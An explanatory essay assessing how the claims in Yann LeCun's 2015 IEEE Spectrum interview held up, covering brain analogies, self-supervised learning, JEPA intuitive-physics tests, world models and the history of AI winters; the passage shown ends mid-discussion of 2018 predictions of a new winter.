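# Yann LeCun's 2015 IEEE Spectrum interview on deep learning, hype and the Singularity, and how its claims held up

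## The interview and the claims it contains

In February 2015 IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, published a long interview by Lee Gomes with Yann LeCun, the French computer scientist who then directed Facebook's artificial intelligence laboratory. The headline began "Facebook AI Director Yann LeCun on His Quest to Unleash Deep Learning". LeCun helped develop deep learning, which is machine learning with networks of many layers, where training rather than an engineer determines what each layer does. He explained how it worked and what it lacked, complained about how people advertised it, and said why he did not believe in the Singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that no one can forecast how human affairs will change. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author best known for the idea, dates it to 2045.

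LeCun expected machines to become intelligent. When the editor Gregory Piatetsky asked him in 2014 whether AI would reach Kurzweil's Singularity, his answer began, "We will have intelligent machines. It's clearly a matter of time" (*Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*). His doubts in 2015 were about the claims people were making for existing methods and how soon better ones would come.

### LeCun and his interviewer

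LeCun took his doctorate in Paris in 1987, did a postdoc at the University of Toronto and joined AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey in 1988, according to Meta's biography, *Yann LeCun*. At Bell Labs he developed the convolutional network, a layered network that applies the same small learned filters across an image, so a filter that detects an edge in one corner also detects it in the others. Neural networks then went out of favour, but LeCun stayed in the field through what Communications of the ACM's *Q&A* calls the years in "the intellectual wilderness". He became a professor at New York University in 2003.

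Facebook hired LeCun in December 2013 to start its AI laboratory. He kept a part-time post at the university but gave up the directorship of its Center for Data Science, according to Ball, a reporter who interviewed him at the time. He wanted the new group to become "the world's most prominent lab in AI research", he said in The Daily Beast's *Facebook's Robot Philosopher King*. MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* reported that the group had 50 researchers during 2015 and planned to reach 100. LeCun therefore had a personal stake in his warnings about hype, because he had seen interest in his field fade once and now depended on his employer's patience with long-term research.

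Gomes had already published one sceptical interview in the same magazine. In October 2014 he spoke to Michael I. Jordan, a Berkeley professor and one of the most respected figures in machine learning. The interview, *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* (2014), opens with an attack on brain metaphors. Jordan called it "patently false" that deep learning draws on an understanding of how the brain processes information. He pointed out that an artificial "neuron" takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a nonlinear function, which is the same arithmetic as logistic regression, a statistical procedure from the 1950s. Networks learn by backpropagation, in which a signal travels backwards from the output and changes the parameters of each layer, and Jordan thought it pretty clear that the brain does not do this. He accepted biology as a source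 of ideas but objected to using it to make claims about what the field had achieved. He placed the Singularity somewhere between philosophy and science fiction and said he had never seen an algorithmic idea come out of it.

The blog post *thoughts regarding michael jordan* (2014) records that Jordan disliked the published piece enough to write a reply. That is a reason to read the LeCun interview with some care too, because Gomes brought his own opinions. He had told Jordan that engineers who speak of "neurons" and "synapses" on their chips commit "an incredible abuse of language". Four months later he asked LeCun for his least favourite definition of deep learning, a question that invites a complaint. LeCun's complaint was sincere, but brains and hype are prominent in the conversation partly because of Gomes's questions.

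### Deep learning in early 2015

By then, deep learning clearly worked for images and speech. Image recognition was usually tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which research groups competed every year. The "top-5 error" is the share of test pictures for which the right label is not among a system's five best guesses. The lowest top-5 error fell from 15.31% in 2012 to 6.66% in 2014 and 3.57% in 2015, against about 5.1% for a human, according to Shakirov's *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (2016). Machines therefore overtook people on this test in the year of LeCun's interview. In speech recognition, Google reported that its word error rate fell from 23% in 2013 to 8% in 2015.

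The test was narrow, as Jordan had stressed to Gomes. A system can name the object in a picture without knowing what would happen if somebody sat on it. Success on the test was still enough to make companies compete for staff. Google, IBM, Microsoft and Facebook were all building up groups, and by some counts most university professors with expertise in deep learning had moved to industry by the time Scientific American published *Springtime for AI* about a year later.

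Alarm about AI grew along with the investment. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Bill Gates also expressed concern. MIT Technology Review reported that many of the people developing the technology found the direst of these statements overblown. LeCun was thus answering both people who promised too much and people who feared too much, and he thought both groups had misjudged how far along the field was.

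### How LeCun explained the method

A Chinese site translated parts of the interview, including some of LeCun's answers, and a blog post, *Artificial intelligence easily taken for granted misconceptions* (2015), translated the Chinese back into rough English. The meaning of these passages is clear, but the wording is not LeCun's.

LeCun asked Gomes to picture a box with a camera, a red light, a green light and a row of knobs. The red light should mean "dog" and the green light "car". Someone shows the box a dog, and if the red light is dim, they turn the knobs a little until it brightens. Then they show it a car and adjust the knobs for the green light. After many small adjustments, the box gives the right answer even for dogs and cars it hasn't been shown before. To work out which way and how far to turn each knob, they calculate the gradient, a list of how much each knob affects the lights.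 LeCun said a typical deep learning system was such a box with 500 million knobs and 1,000 lights, trained on 10 million pictures.

Older systems had fewer layers, and LeCun called them shallow. A linear classifier, which adds up a weighted list of measurements, can recognise images only if somebody first works out which measurements to take, and that is slow and difficult. More flexible shallow methods can start from the raw pixels, but they would have to be impractically large to recognise objects well. A deep network, which typically has 5 to 20 layers, learns for itself which measurements to take from the pixels. "Deep" refers to the number of layers, not to depth of understanding, and LeCun agreed that this was a little funny.

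He was harsher about projects that tried to reproduce the brain. He applied the physicist Richard Feynman's phrase "cargo cult science", meaning work that looks like science but lacks the substance, to researchers who simulate neurons in great detail on a supercomputer and hope that intelligence will emerge. He thought that much of the European Union's Human Brain Project rested on this hope. He considered IBM's TrueNorth, a chip with a million artificial neurons, a wasted chance because its designers had stayed too close to biology instead of building a chip for convolutional networks, which he thought would have been useful at once.

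LeCun advised taking inspiration from the brain without copying it. He compared copying it to the work of nineteenth-century inventors who imitated birds, including their feathers, with little success. He used the comparison again in his 2016 inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, *L'apprentissage Profond*, where his example was Clément Ader, who modelled an aircraft on the bat. Ader's machine did leave the ground in 1890, thirteen years before the Wright brothers flew, so copying had some value.

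### The claims

Seven claims in the interview are specific enough to check. The first three describe the systems of 2015. The other four are a causal claim about the past, a forecast about industry, an argument about growth curves and a judgement about what is worth worrying about.

1. Deep learning does not work like the brain. In the exchanges that Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical* reproduces, LeCun allowed that it takes some inspiration from biology but called it "very, very far from what the brain actually does". Many components came from theory, intuition or experiment. He spoke of "units" where others spoke of neurons.

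2. What works in practice is supervised learning, that is, training on examples that people have labelled with the right answer. LeCun said that every industrial application of deep learning was of this type. A system needed a few million examples and several days or weeks of computing.

3. The brain is much better at unsupervised learning, which is learning from data without labels, and artificial systems therefore lack some very basic principles of biological learning. LeCun's example was a baby, who finds out without instruction that the world has three dimensions and that an object hidden behind another is still there.

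4. AI has gone through several winters "because people claimed things they couldn't deliver". An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for AI research, and interest in it, fall sharply after disappointed expectations.

5. Industry will not stay with supervised learning. Unsupervised techniques already worked, LeCun said, but anyone could beat them by collecting more labelled data. "But it won't be that way in the future."

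6. Progress that looks exponential will very likely run into a physical, economic or societal limit and level off. Here LeCun credited the physicist Neil Gershenfeld with the remark that the first part of a sigmoid looks much like an exponential. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts almost flat, climbs faster and faster up to an inflection point, and then slows and flattens towards a ceiling.

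7. Some things are worth worrying about today, and others are so far out that they are material for science fiction. The case under discussion was the downloading of human consciousness into computers. LeCun did not expect it "anytime soon", but when Gomes suggested "ever", he refused to go that far.

LeCun also said in the interview that Kurzweil had contributed nothing to the science of AI. Walter Hehl, a reader commenting on Rough Type, thought this too harsh, since Kurzweil had pioneered character recognition in the 1970s with a machine that read print aloud to blind people. Either way, Kurzweil's publication record is weak evidence about whether his forecast will come true.

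### How to grade them

LeCun gave no probabilities and almost no dates. The closest he came to a probability was "very likely", in the remark about limits. The one figure in the exchange about consciousness, 30 years, was Gomes's. Other researchers of the period made more specific predictions. Jordan told Gomes that a "big-data winter" would arrive within two to five years, which meant by October 2019 at the latest, and added "I am predicting that". Shakirov quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, whose probability curve for the arrival of human-level AI peaked at 2025 and had a mean of 2028. LeCun gave a time frame only later, when he said that researchers were still decades away from machines that match human intelligence (Castellanos, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*, 2017). It would be unfair to treat that estimate as part of the 2015 interview.

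The descriptions should be judged against the systems of 2015. If a later system learns well without labels, LeCun was still right to say that those of his day mostly did not. The judgment also depends on what counts as unsupervised learning. Shakirov, writing a year later, concluded that the field had powerful unsupervised learning because he counted the language models of the time. The statement about missing principles is harder to judge than the others because LeCun inferred it from the brain's better performance. Engineers might reach similar performance by a method that biology does not use, in which case he would have been right that something was missing but wrong about how much it mattered.

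The causal claim depends on whether inflated promises came before the earlier collapses in funding, and whether funding would have fallen anyway. Events after 2015 can't change the answer to either question. In the retranslated passages of *Artificial intelligence easily taken for granted misconceptions*, LeCun warns that inflated expectations among funders, investors and the public could easily bring on a new winter, but he does not predict one. A decade of hype with no winter would count only against the word "easily".

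LeCun's forecast about supervised learning had no deadline beyond "in the future", so it could never quite fail. December 2026, nearly twelve years later, is a reasonable point at which to judge it. Deciding what counts as unsupervised is harder. LeCun later preferred the term self-supervised learning, which means training a system to predict a hidden part of its data from the rest, so that the answers come from the data. In 2015 he was drawing a contrast with learning from labels supplied by a person, and in that sense self-supervised learning is unsupervised, though a strict reader could call it supervision under another name.

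The argument about growth curves can be checked by asking whether its conclusion follows and whether LeCun had any evidence about where the ceiling lies. He named kinds of limit but did not say at what level any of them would apply. Continued rapid progress does not refute the argument, because every sigmoid has a steep stretch.

A judgement about worry can be sensible when it is made and still turn out badly, so this one should be graded both on what people knew in 2015 and on what happened later. It should also be read in context. Gomes had asked about minds in computers, not about Musk's fear that AI might endanger humanity, so quoting the science-fiction remark as LeCun's answer to Musk stretches its meaning.

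## The limits of 2015 deep learning and what overcame them

LeCun predicted that industry would stop relying on labelled examples, although training on them had so far outperformed every alternative, including the one he had worked on.

### Learning from labelled pictures

A linear classifier fails on raw pixels because each weight can only make brightness at one spot count for or against "dog". Dogs can be black or white and can stand anywhere in the frame, so brightness at one spot is hardly evidence of whether the picture shows a dog. Engineers therefore had to write programs that measured edges and corners first. A support vector machine, which judges a new picture by its similarity to selected training pictures, can start from pixels. But it would need stored examples for every position, size and kind of lighting, which is why LeCun said it would have to be gigantic.

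Geoffrey Hinton and two students won the ImageNet contest in 2012 with a deep network. According to MIT Technology Review, its first layers had learned to detect edges and corners, while later layers responded to shapes and eventually to dogs or people. Nobody had programmed the network to do this. It was trained by supervised learning, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had used in the 1950s on a machine with 400 light detectors and eight simulated neurons. His procedure did not work for networks with several layers, but backpropagation later made it possible to train them.

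Supervised training needs a single number, the loss, that measures how wrong the network is. The usual choice is

loss = −log p(label | picture)

where p(label | picture) is the probability that the network gives to the label a person chose. Suppose someone has labelled a picture "dog" and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.2. The loss, with natural logarithms, is 1.61. At a probability of 0.9 it would be 0.11. Training moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers this number, as with the knobs on LeCun's box. The formula can't be evaluated at all until a person has supplied the label.

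### Why unlabelled data lost

In the mid-2000s Hinton, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Ng hoped to need far fewer labels by "pre-training" deep networks on unlabelled data, so that a network learned the regularities in pictures before it saw any labels. LeCun told Gomes that they had quite a bit of success with this. In the end the field succeeded with ordinary supervised learning using convolutional networks, a method that was already over 20 years old.

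It makes sense that extra labels beat the unsupervised techniques of 2015 when the task was fixed. Labels train the model on the distinction the company cares about, whereas many of the regularities in unlabelled pictures involve lighting or background. For a company with money to spend, paying people to label another million pictures was also safer than trying to invent a new learning method.

LeCun's clearest forecast in the interview was about industry's reliance on labels: "But it won't be that way in the future." His reason was that humans and animals don't learn from labels. The figures in his example of the box with knobs also support his forecast. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries at most about 10 bits of information, so 10 million labels carry at most about 100 million bits, or a fifth of a bit for each of the 500 million knobs. The pictures contain far more information,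 but supervised training uses it only as far as it helps predict the label.

### Text supplies its own answers

Researchers were already training networks on unlabelled text when LeCun gave the interview. MIT Technology Review described software that ran through text and calculated how to predict each word from its neighbours. The software represented every word as a list of numbers, and the difference between "king" and "queen" was the same as that between "husband" and "wife". Few people expected this work to lead to software that could hold a general conversation. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, told the magazine that there might never be enough annotated data for language, and that software would have to learn more like a toddler, without explicit instruction.

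Language models get round the shortage of annotations by predicting each word from the words before it. Their loss is

loss = −Σ log p(word | all the words before it)

where Σ means adding up over every word in the text. (In practice the units are "tokens", which are often pieces of words.) Take the sentence "The ball rolled under the sofa", leave aside its first word, and suppose that a half-trained model gives these probabilities:

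| Words so far | Next word | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | ball | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| The ball | rolled | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The ball rolled | under | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The ball rolled under | the | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| The ball rolled under the | sofa | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The loss is 12.02. The six-word sentence supplied five training questions and their answers. To give "sofa" a higher probability, the model has to learn something about what balls roll under, or at least what people write that they roll under. Nobody has to label anything, so the training set can be as large as the supply of text.

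Two lines of models made this the standard method. In 2018 Google trained BERT by hiding about 15% of the words in a passage and having the network fill them in from the words on both sides. A company could then use a few thousand labelled examples, instead of millions, to adapt BERT to a task such as sorting customer complaints. OpenAI trained its GPT models, the first also in 2018, to predict the next word. By 2020 GPT-3, which had 175 billion adjustable parameters, could do many tasks without further training after seeing a handful of examples in the request.

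Labels returned in the steps after pre-training, which LeCun and Manyika (2026) describe in *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation in the journal Daedalus. In supervised learning, experts write example answers and developers train the system to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the system produces many outputs, people rate them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. If the output is a program or a mathematical proof, a computer can run or check it, so no human rater is needed. The models of 2026 combine all of these methods. LeCun complains that the expert answers get "ridiculously expensive" as the range of questions grows, and that there is always a long tail of questions that nobody thought to include.

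LeCun's forecast came true in the most commercially important part of the field. He never said that labels would disappear, and many companies still train image classifiers on them.

LeCun told Manyika that he had advocated self-supervised learning (SSL) for many years but "did not expect that its success would be primarily in NLP" (natural language processing). He had spent at least ten years working on video prediction, hoping that a system trained to predict what happens next would learn that the world is three-dimensional and that objects move independently. "As it turns out, SSL from video is much harder than from text", he said. His explanation is that a language has a finite number of words, so a model can give a probability to each of them, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video.

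Next-word prediction may not be the unsupervised learning LeCun had in mind. Mathematically, it uses the supervised loss with the next word as the label. A better objection is that the people who wrote the text had already divided the world into categories such as balls and sofas, and had mostly written down things worth saying. A baby has to learn without that help. Still, the forecast was about labels, and nobody had to label the text. The comparison with a baby is more relevant to LeCun's other claim, that artificial systems "are missing some very basic principles of biological learning".

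### Testing machines the way psychologists test infants

LeCun's approach to the problem of video is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers, its representation, and a predictor guesses the representation of the part that the researchers have hidden. The loss is the distance between the two:

loss = | predictor(encoder(visible part)) − encoder′(hidden part) |

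The system never has to predict pixels, so the encoder can drop unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. But the encoder could also drop everything and give the same output for every video, which would make prediction perfect but useless. To prevent this, encoder′ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder that the loss doesn't adjust directly.

Developmental psychologists show infants a possible event and an impossible one, and take longer staring as a sign of surprise. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, applied the same test to V-JEPA, the video version of his design. The researchers measured surprise by the system's prediction error and counted an answer as correct if the error was higher for the impossible video of a pair, so guessing would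 score 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple animated scenes, but only 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. A system that predicted pixels did little better than untrained networks. So did two multimodal language models, although their test was different because the researchers had to ask them in words which video was impossible.

The 98% result is relevant to an old dispute in psychology. In the interview, LeCun said of the baby's concepts, "You're not born with these concepts; you learn them." But many psychologists think infants start with some built-in "core knowledge" of objects. Garrido and colleagues showed that a general learning procedure can acquire some of this knowledge. Even training on just 128 hours of video was enough to score over 70% on every property they considered. Their result doesn't establish that infants learn it this way. V-JEPA was also close to chance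 on solidity and collisions, where objects affect each other.

It did much worse in more realistic scenes. For *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) made 1,416 videos with detailed lighting, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden behind others for longer. The videos come in sets of four. In two videos of one set, a ball rolls down a path and either bounces off a brick obstacle or goes straight through it. In the other two there is no obstacle, so going straight on is normal and bouncing is impossible. A system that predicts one of the movements less accurately, whether or not the obstacle is there, gets half of the pairs of possible and impossible videos right.

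| | IntPhys (simple scenes) | IntPhys 2 (main set) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (language-based) | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | not listed | 96.4% |

The original IntPhys also used sets of four, so a preference for one movement can't explain the 98%. Memory might explain part of the drop, since V-JEPA typically handles three or four seconds at a time and the new videos last about ten. The models' figures are the best of several runs and date from mid-2025. A language-based system from late 2026 could do considerably better than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

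One possible explanation is that the models were trained on the wrong videos. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of head-camera recordings from three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, the same as chance, and three other models, including a V-JEPA 2, scored between 52% and 54%. The recordings cover only a small part of what a child sees, and they leave out what the child was trying to do. Su and colleagues suspect that the second gap matters, because a child who pushes a cup learns what pushing does.

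Later work casts doubt on the measure itself. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, simulated a ball that falls towards either a solid platform or a gap, and then either stops at that height or keeps falling. The ball should stop only if there is a platform. With or without the platform, V-JEPA 2's average prediction error was higher when the ball stopped, so the error tracked the ball's movement rather than whether that movement was possible. They also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representations. It distinguished possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 about 58% of the time, so the representations contain some physical information, but not much that this classifier could use.

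*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) compared a model's error over the whole picture with its error at the place where the impossible event happens. For one small V-JEPA model, early in its training on infants' head-camera video, the two measures gave different answers on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%). On 19 of those 43, the model got the right answer only because of errors elsewhere in the picture.

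The 2026 successors have not closed the gap. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports 57.8% on GRASP for a version that also learns from physical measurements over time, against 50.7% for the original V-JEPA and 55.6% for a V-JEPA with extra training on video alone. Most of the gain came from the extra video. The 50.7% is well below the 66% that Garrido and colleagues reported on GRASP, perhaps partly because they picked the context length that gave the best score, while the newer test fixed it in advance. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), prediction error rises when an object suddenly jumps elsewhere, but the test environments are simple simulations. Hristov and colleagues found that colour changes also raise the model's error.

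Together, the tests support LeCun's claim that something is missing, but they don't show what it is. It could be a principle of learning, as he thinks, but longer memory or experience of acting might also be enough.

### World models and the case against language

LeCun now argues that the missing ingredient is a world model, a learned model that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an action. A system that has one can plan by trying out actions in the model before taking any. To build such a system, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, first trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. They then trained a second predictor on under 62 hours of robot arm recordings to learn the effects of the arm's movements. Given a photograph of the goal, the robot's program tries many sequences of movements in the model, picks the one whose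 predicted outcome is closest to the photograph, carries out the first movement and plans again.

The arm worked in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a rival system that imitates recorded actions, succeeded in 15% and 10%. A version that planned with Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and was worse at handling objects. This is good evidence for predicting representations instead of pixels, though there were only ten trials per task in each laboratory. The researchers also had to try several camera positions to find one that worked, and they gave the arm photographs of the intermediate steps.

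LeCun has often said that no robot is as capable as a house cat, which needs no such photographs. He told Manyika that current AI doesn't come close to animals in understanding the physical world or in planning. He left Meta to work on AI with these abilities, and his company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), raised $1.03 billion within three months of its founding, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). It has no product to judge yet. In September 2026, AMI's Michael Rabbat said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

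One of LeCun's arguments is about the quantity of data. In Paris in July, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). But V-JEPA 2's training collection contains over 50 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, and the model still scored 57.5% on IntPhys 2. If children do better with so much less, the amount of visual data can't be the main difference. This fits LeCun's 2015 remarks about missing principles better than it fits his argument about quantity.

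Other researchers are building world models that do generate images. World Labs, computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company, announced one that produces up to a minute of video from a photograph and keeps the scene consistent in three dimensions (World Labs' *Atlas* (2026)). LeCun thinks predicting pixels is hopeless because nobody can write down a probability for every possible frame. But a generator only has to produce one plausible continuation, which is easier. Attractive videos don't show whether a model can also tell a possible event from an impossible one.

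The best evidence against LeCun's view comes from language models. In 2015 he told MIT Technology Review that he wanted a computer that reads about a man leaving a room with a bottle in his hand to understand that the bottle is gone too. He considered this common sense about physical reality, and the hard part of language. Language models now handle such sentences easily, and the early ones learned to do it from text alone. They also write large programs and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. LeCun objects that a pure language model does not search for a solution, and that systems which generate many answers and pick the best do only a very primitive kind of search. That may be true, but these systems have achieved much more with it than his argument would suggest, especially where a computer can check the answer.

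LeCun's case is still strongest on physical skill. Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) that chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug. Picking one up involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup, which he considers much more complex than predicting the next word.

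Driving is a mixed case. Convolutional networks made automatic emergency braking possible within a few years, and LeCun credits it with a 40% reduction in frontal collisions. Waymo's cars carry paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. LeCun usually answers that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while driverless cars need enormous amounts of data, and Waymo's also rely on laser sensors and detailed maps. He is right about the difference in how they learn, but at least in this case engineers have found a way to do without the missing principles.

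## Whether hype brought another AI winter

LeCun wanted researchers to be frank about the limits of their systems because he believed exaggeration had hurt the field before. In an exchange that Rough Type reproduces, he told Gomes that his least favourite description of deep learning was "It works just like the brain." He said the comparison gives the method an "aura of magic", which is dangerous because it leads people to claim things that are not true. When the systems fall short, funders lose patience and an AI winter follows.

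Comparing AI to the brain does more damage than most exaggerations because a brain can already do everything people hope AI will do. Someone who believes a program works like a brain has reason to expect common sense from it, even if the program has only ever sorted photographs.

### What LeCun asked of researchers

"Our models do not aspire to be models of the brain," LeCun told Gomes, "and we don't make claims of neural relevance." A model of the brain has to match what neuroscientists measure, but LeCun kept a component if it made the network work better, whether or not neurons work that way. Jordan listed some of the differences in *Machine Learning Maestro Michael Jordan* (2014): deep learning systems have no spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send, and no dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive them.

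Deep learning did take inspiration from the brain, though. Bengio wrote in Scientific American that the design of convolutional networks draws on the layered structure of the visual cortex. In his Paris lecture, LeCun called the brain an "existence proof" of intelligent machines. That comparison is fair because it implies only that intelligence is possible, not how close any machine has come to it. His broader denial that deep learning works like the brain has also held up. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb says that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all".

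LeCun said researchers had to strike a delicate balance. They should be optimistic about what they can achieve without overselling it, and explain how hard the work is without making it sound hopeless. He wanted them to be honest with themselves as well as with funders, employers, colleagues and the public. He said hype comes from people who are "either dishonest or self-deluded", and that it makes life harder for serious scientists, who have to compete with them for money and attention.

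The idea was old in AI. Drew McDermott scolded the field in 1976 for abandoning self-discipline, according to ACM Queue's *Research for Practice*. He complained, among other things, that programmers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then believed the names. LeCun preferred "units" to "neurons" for a similar reason.

LeCun's two categories leave out people who are honestly mistaken. Bengio says in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* that results that "look magical" come from many years of small steps. A reporter who sees only the result can exaggerate in good faith. LeCun's own record is also open to criticism. Marcus points out in *The false glorification of Yann LeCun* that LeCun was promoting Meta's language models as "amazing work" in November 2022. That month, Meta withdrew the public demonstration of one of them, Galactica, after three days of complaints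 about invented science. Marcus has feuded with LeCun for years and is not a neutral judge, but his complaint is reasonable by LeCun's own standard.

### The winter of the 1970s

Britain offers the best case for LeCun's explanation. In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's AI research, asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, to review it. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and comments from other scientists. Lighthill found that the publicised claims had gone beyond what most researchers expected, and wrote of "the lamentable failure of such inflated predictions". In 1972, respected scientists were still writing to him that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000.

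He blamed much of the disappointment on the "combinatorial explosion". Suppose a program is looking for a sequence of moves and has ten choices at each step. There are 100,000 possible sequences of five moves and ten billion of ten moves:

10⁵ = 100,000  10¹⁰ = 10,000,000,000

A computer a thousand times as fast could search only three moves further. A program that stacked blocks on a table was therefore poor evidence that a similar program would soon work in a kitchen. Researchers who thought otherwise had misjudged the mathematics, but they were not necessarily dishonest.

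Lighthill approved of practical automation and of computer models of the nervous system. He rejected the work between them, which he called "Building Robots", and doubted that AI was a coherent field. According to Bushell's *Brain boxes* (2025), money for basic AI research in Britain soon dried up, and confidence did not return for almost a decade.

But the promises were not the only cause. Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main centres, wanted expensive American computers, and Bushell says the council seems to have worried about the cost. The Edinburgh group was also quarrelling over administrative duties and access to equipment, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, one of its leading scientists, sided with Lighthill. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) shows that the council gave Lighthill guidance before he began, and argues that he had believed throughout his career that the best research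 was closely tied to practical problems. Given that belief, he might well have opposed robot research even if nobody had oversold it.

It is also unclear how far this winter extended beyond Britain. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* argues that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s. American funders did become stricter, but partly for a reason unrelated to AI's promises. According to zsjunai's *First winter*, the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 led DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to demand a clear link to defence. But *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) records that a 1973 Defense Department study was as negative about AI's prospects as Lighthill was, so disappointment had some influence in America too.

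### Expert systems and neural networks

The boom of the 1980s was in expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules collected from human specialists. In 1984 Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, two veterans of the field, warned that pessimism would spread from researchers to the press and then to funders. The industry began to collapse three years later. *Comments on Martin Lam's article* quotes a Wall Street Journal headline from July 1990, "Slow Growth, Big Cutbacks".

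Overselling contributed, but so did cheap hardware. Many expert systems ran on costly computers built for the programming language Lisp, and *AI Winter Sets In* describes how personal computers destroyed the market for those machines. The computer scientist James Hendler adds a cause that is almost the reverse of LeCun's. In *NLP Meets the World* (2025), he argues that expert systems had succeeded in industry, but that AI researchers "disowned" them and turned to problems on which they had made less progress, which left the field with little credit for what it had delivered.

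The history of neural networks, a boom followed by neglect, fits LeCun's explanation well. Rosenblatt predicted that his perceptron might eventually "learn, make decisions, and translate languages", according to *AI winter*. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of such machines, and funding for the approach was scarce for more than a decade. According to an interview quoted in *Chomsky and the origins of AI research*, the field was practically dead when LeCun was a student in the 1980s, and other scientists considered it taboo.

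Hype is a poor explanation for the second period of neglect, which LeCun endured as an established researcher from the later 1990s. Bengio writes that around 2005 it was difficult to publish on neural networks or even persuade graduate students to work on them. One reason was that many researchers believed training would get stuck at a "local minimum", a setting that is far from the best but that no small adjustment can improve. Bengio and others later found that in large networks most local minima are nearly as good as the best. Researchers also lacked enough labelled data and fast enough computers. Overclaiming may have damaged the reputation of neural networks, but making more modest claims would not have given researchers the graphics processors they needed.

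So LeCun's "because" overstates the role of hype. Inflated promises came before the collapses of the 1970s and 1980s and probably made them worse, but in both cases funders or customers had other reasons to leave. British robotics would quite possibly have lost its funding anyway.

### Broken promises after 2015

One of the first disappointments after the interview came from Facebook, LeCun's employer. In August 2015 it began testing M, an assistant that was supposed to book restaurants, buy presents and answer almost any request. Contract workers handled whatever the software could not, and the software was meant to learn from them until it could take over. MacWright's *Remember the winter* reports that M reached only 30% automation. Facebook closed it in January 2018.

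IBM's Watson was a more expensive failure. After the system won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM promoted it as an adviser to doctors. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a Watson project, then shelved it without using it on patients. IBM sold most of its Watson health business in 2022. Winning a quiz is a narrower task than advising doctors, a bit like stacking blocks on Lighthill's table, because quiz questions have short, known answers and treatment decisions usually don't.

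Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) listed promises about driverless cars: Musk had said in 2015 that a fully autonomous car would be on the road in 2018, General Motors was aiming for 2019 and Ford for 2021. All three dates passed without the promised cars. Piekniewski (2018), in *AI winter*, quotes a source at General Motors who told Reuters, "Nothing is on schedule." Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint driverless-car company, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024.

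### The winter that forecasters expected

These failures persuaded some people that another AI winter was coming. Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, made the most detailed case in VentureBeat's *The AI winter is well on its way* (2018). Some of his evidence was thin. He counted Andrew Ng's tweets, which had fallen from 0.80 a day in 2016 to 0.26, and took LeCun's move from head of research to chief AI scientist as a sign that companies were losing interest.

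Piekniewski's main argument was better. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, had about 60 million parameters. Image classifiers had since used up to about 100 times as much computing and then stopped improving much. He asked whether anyone could train a network a thousand times as big as AlexNet and get qualitatively better results, and answered, "Apparently not." Two years later, GPT-3 did get qualitatively better results, with nearly 3,000 times as many parameters as AlexNet. Piekniewski was right that labels carry too little information to train so large a network, and he proposed prediction as the remedy. But he meant predicting what a camera records, and the breakthrough came from predicting text.

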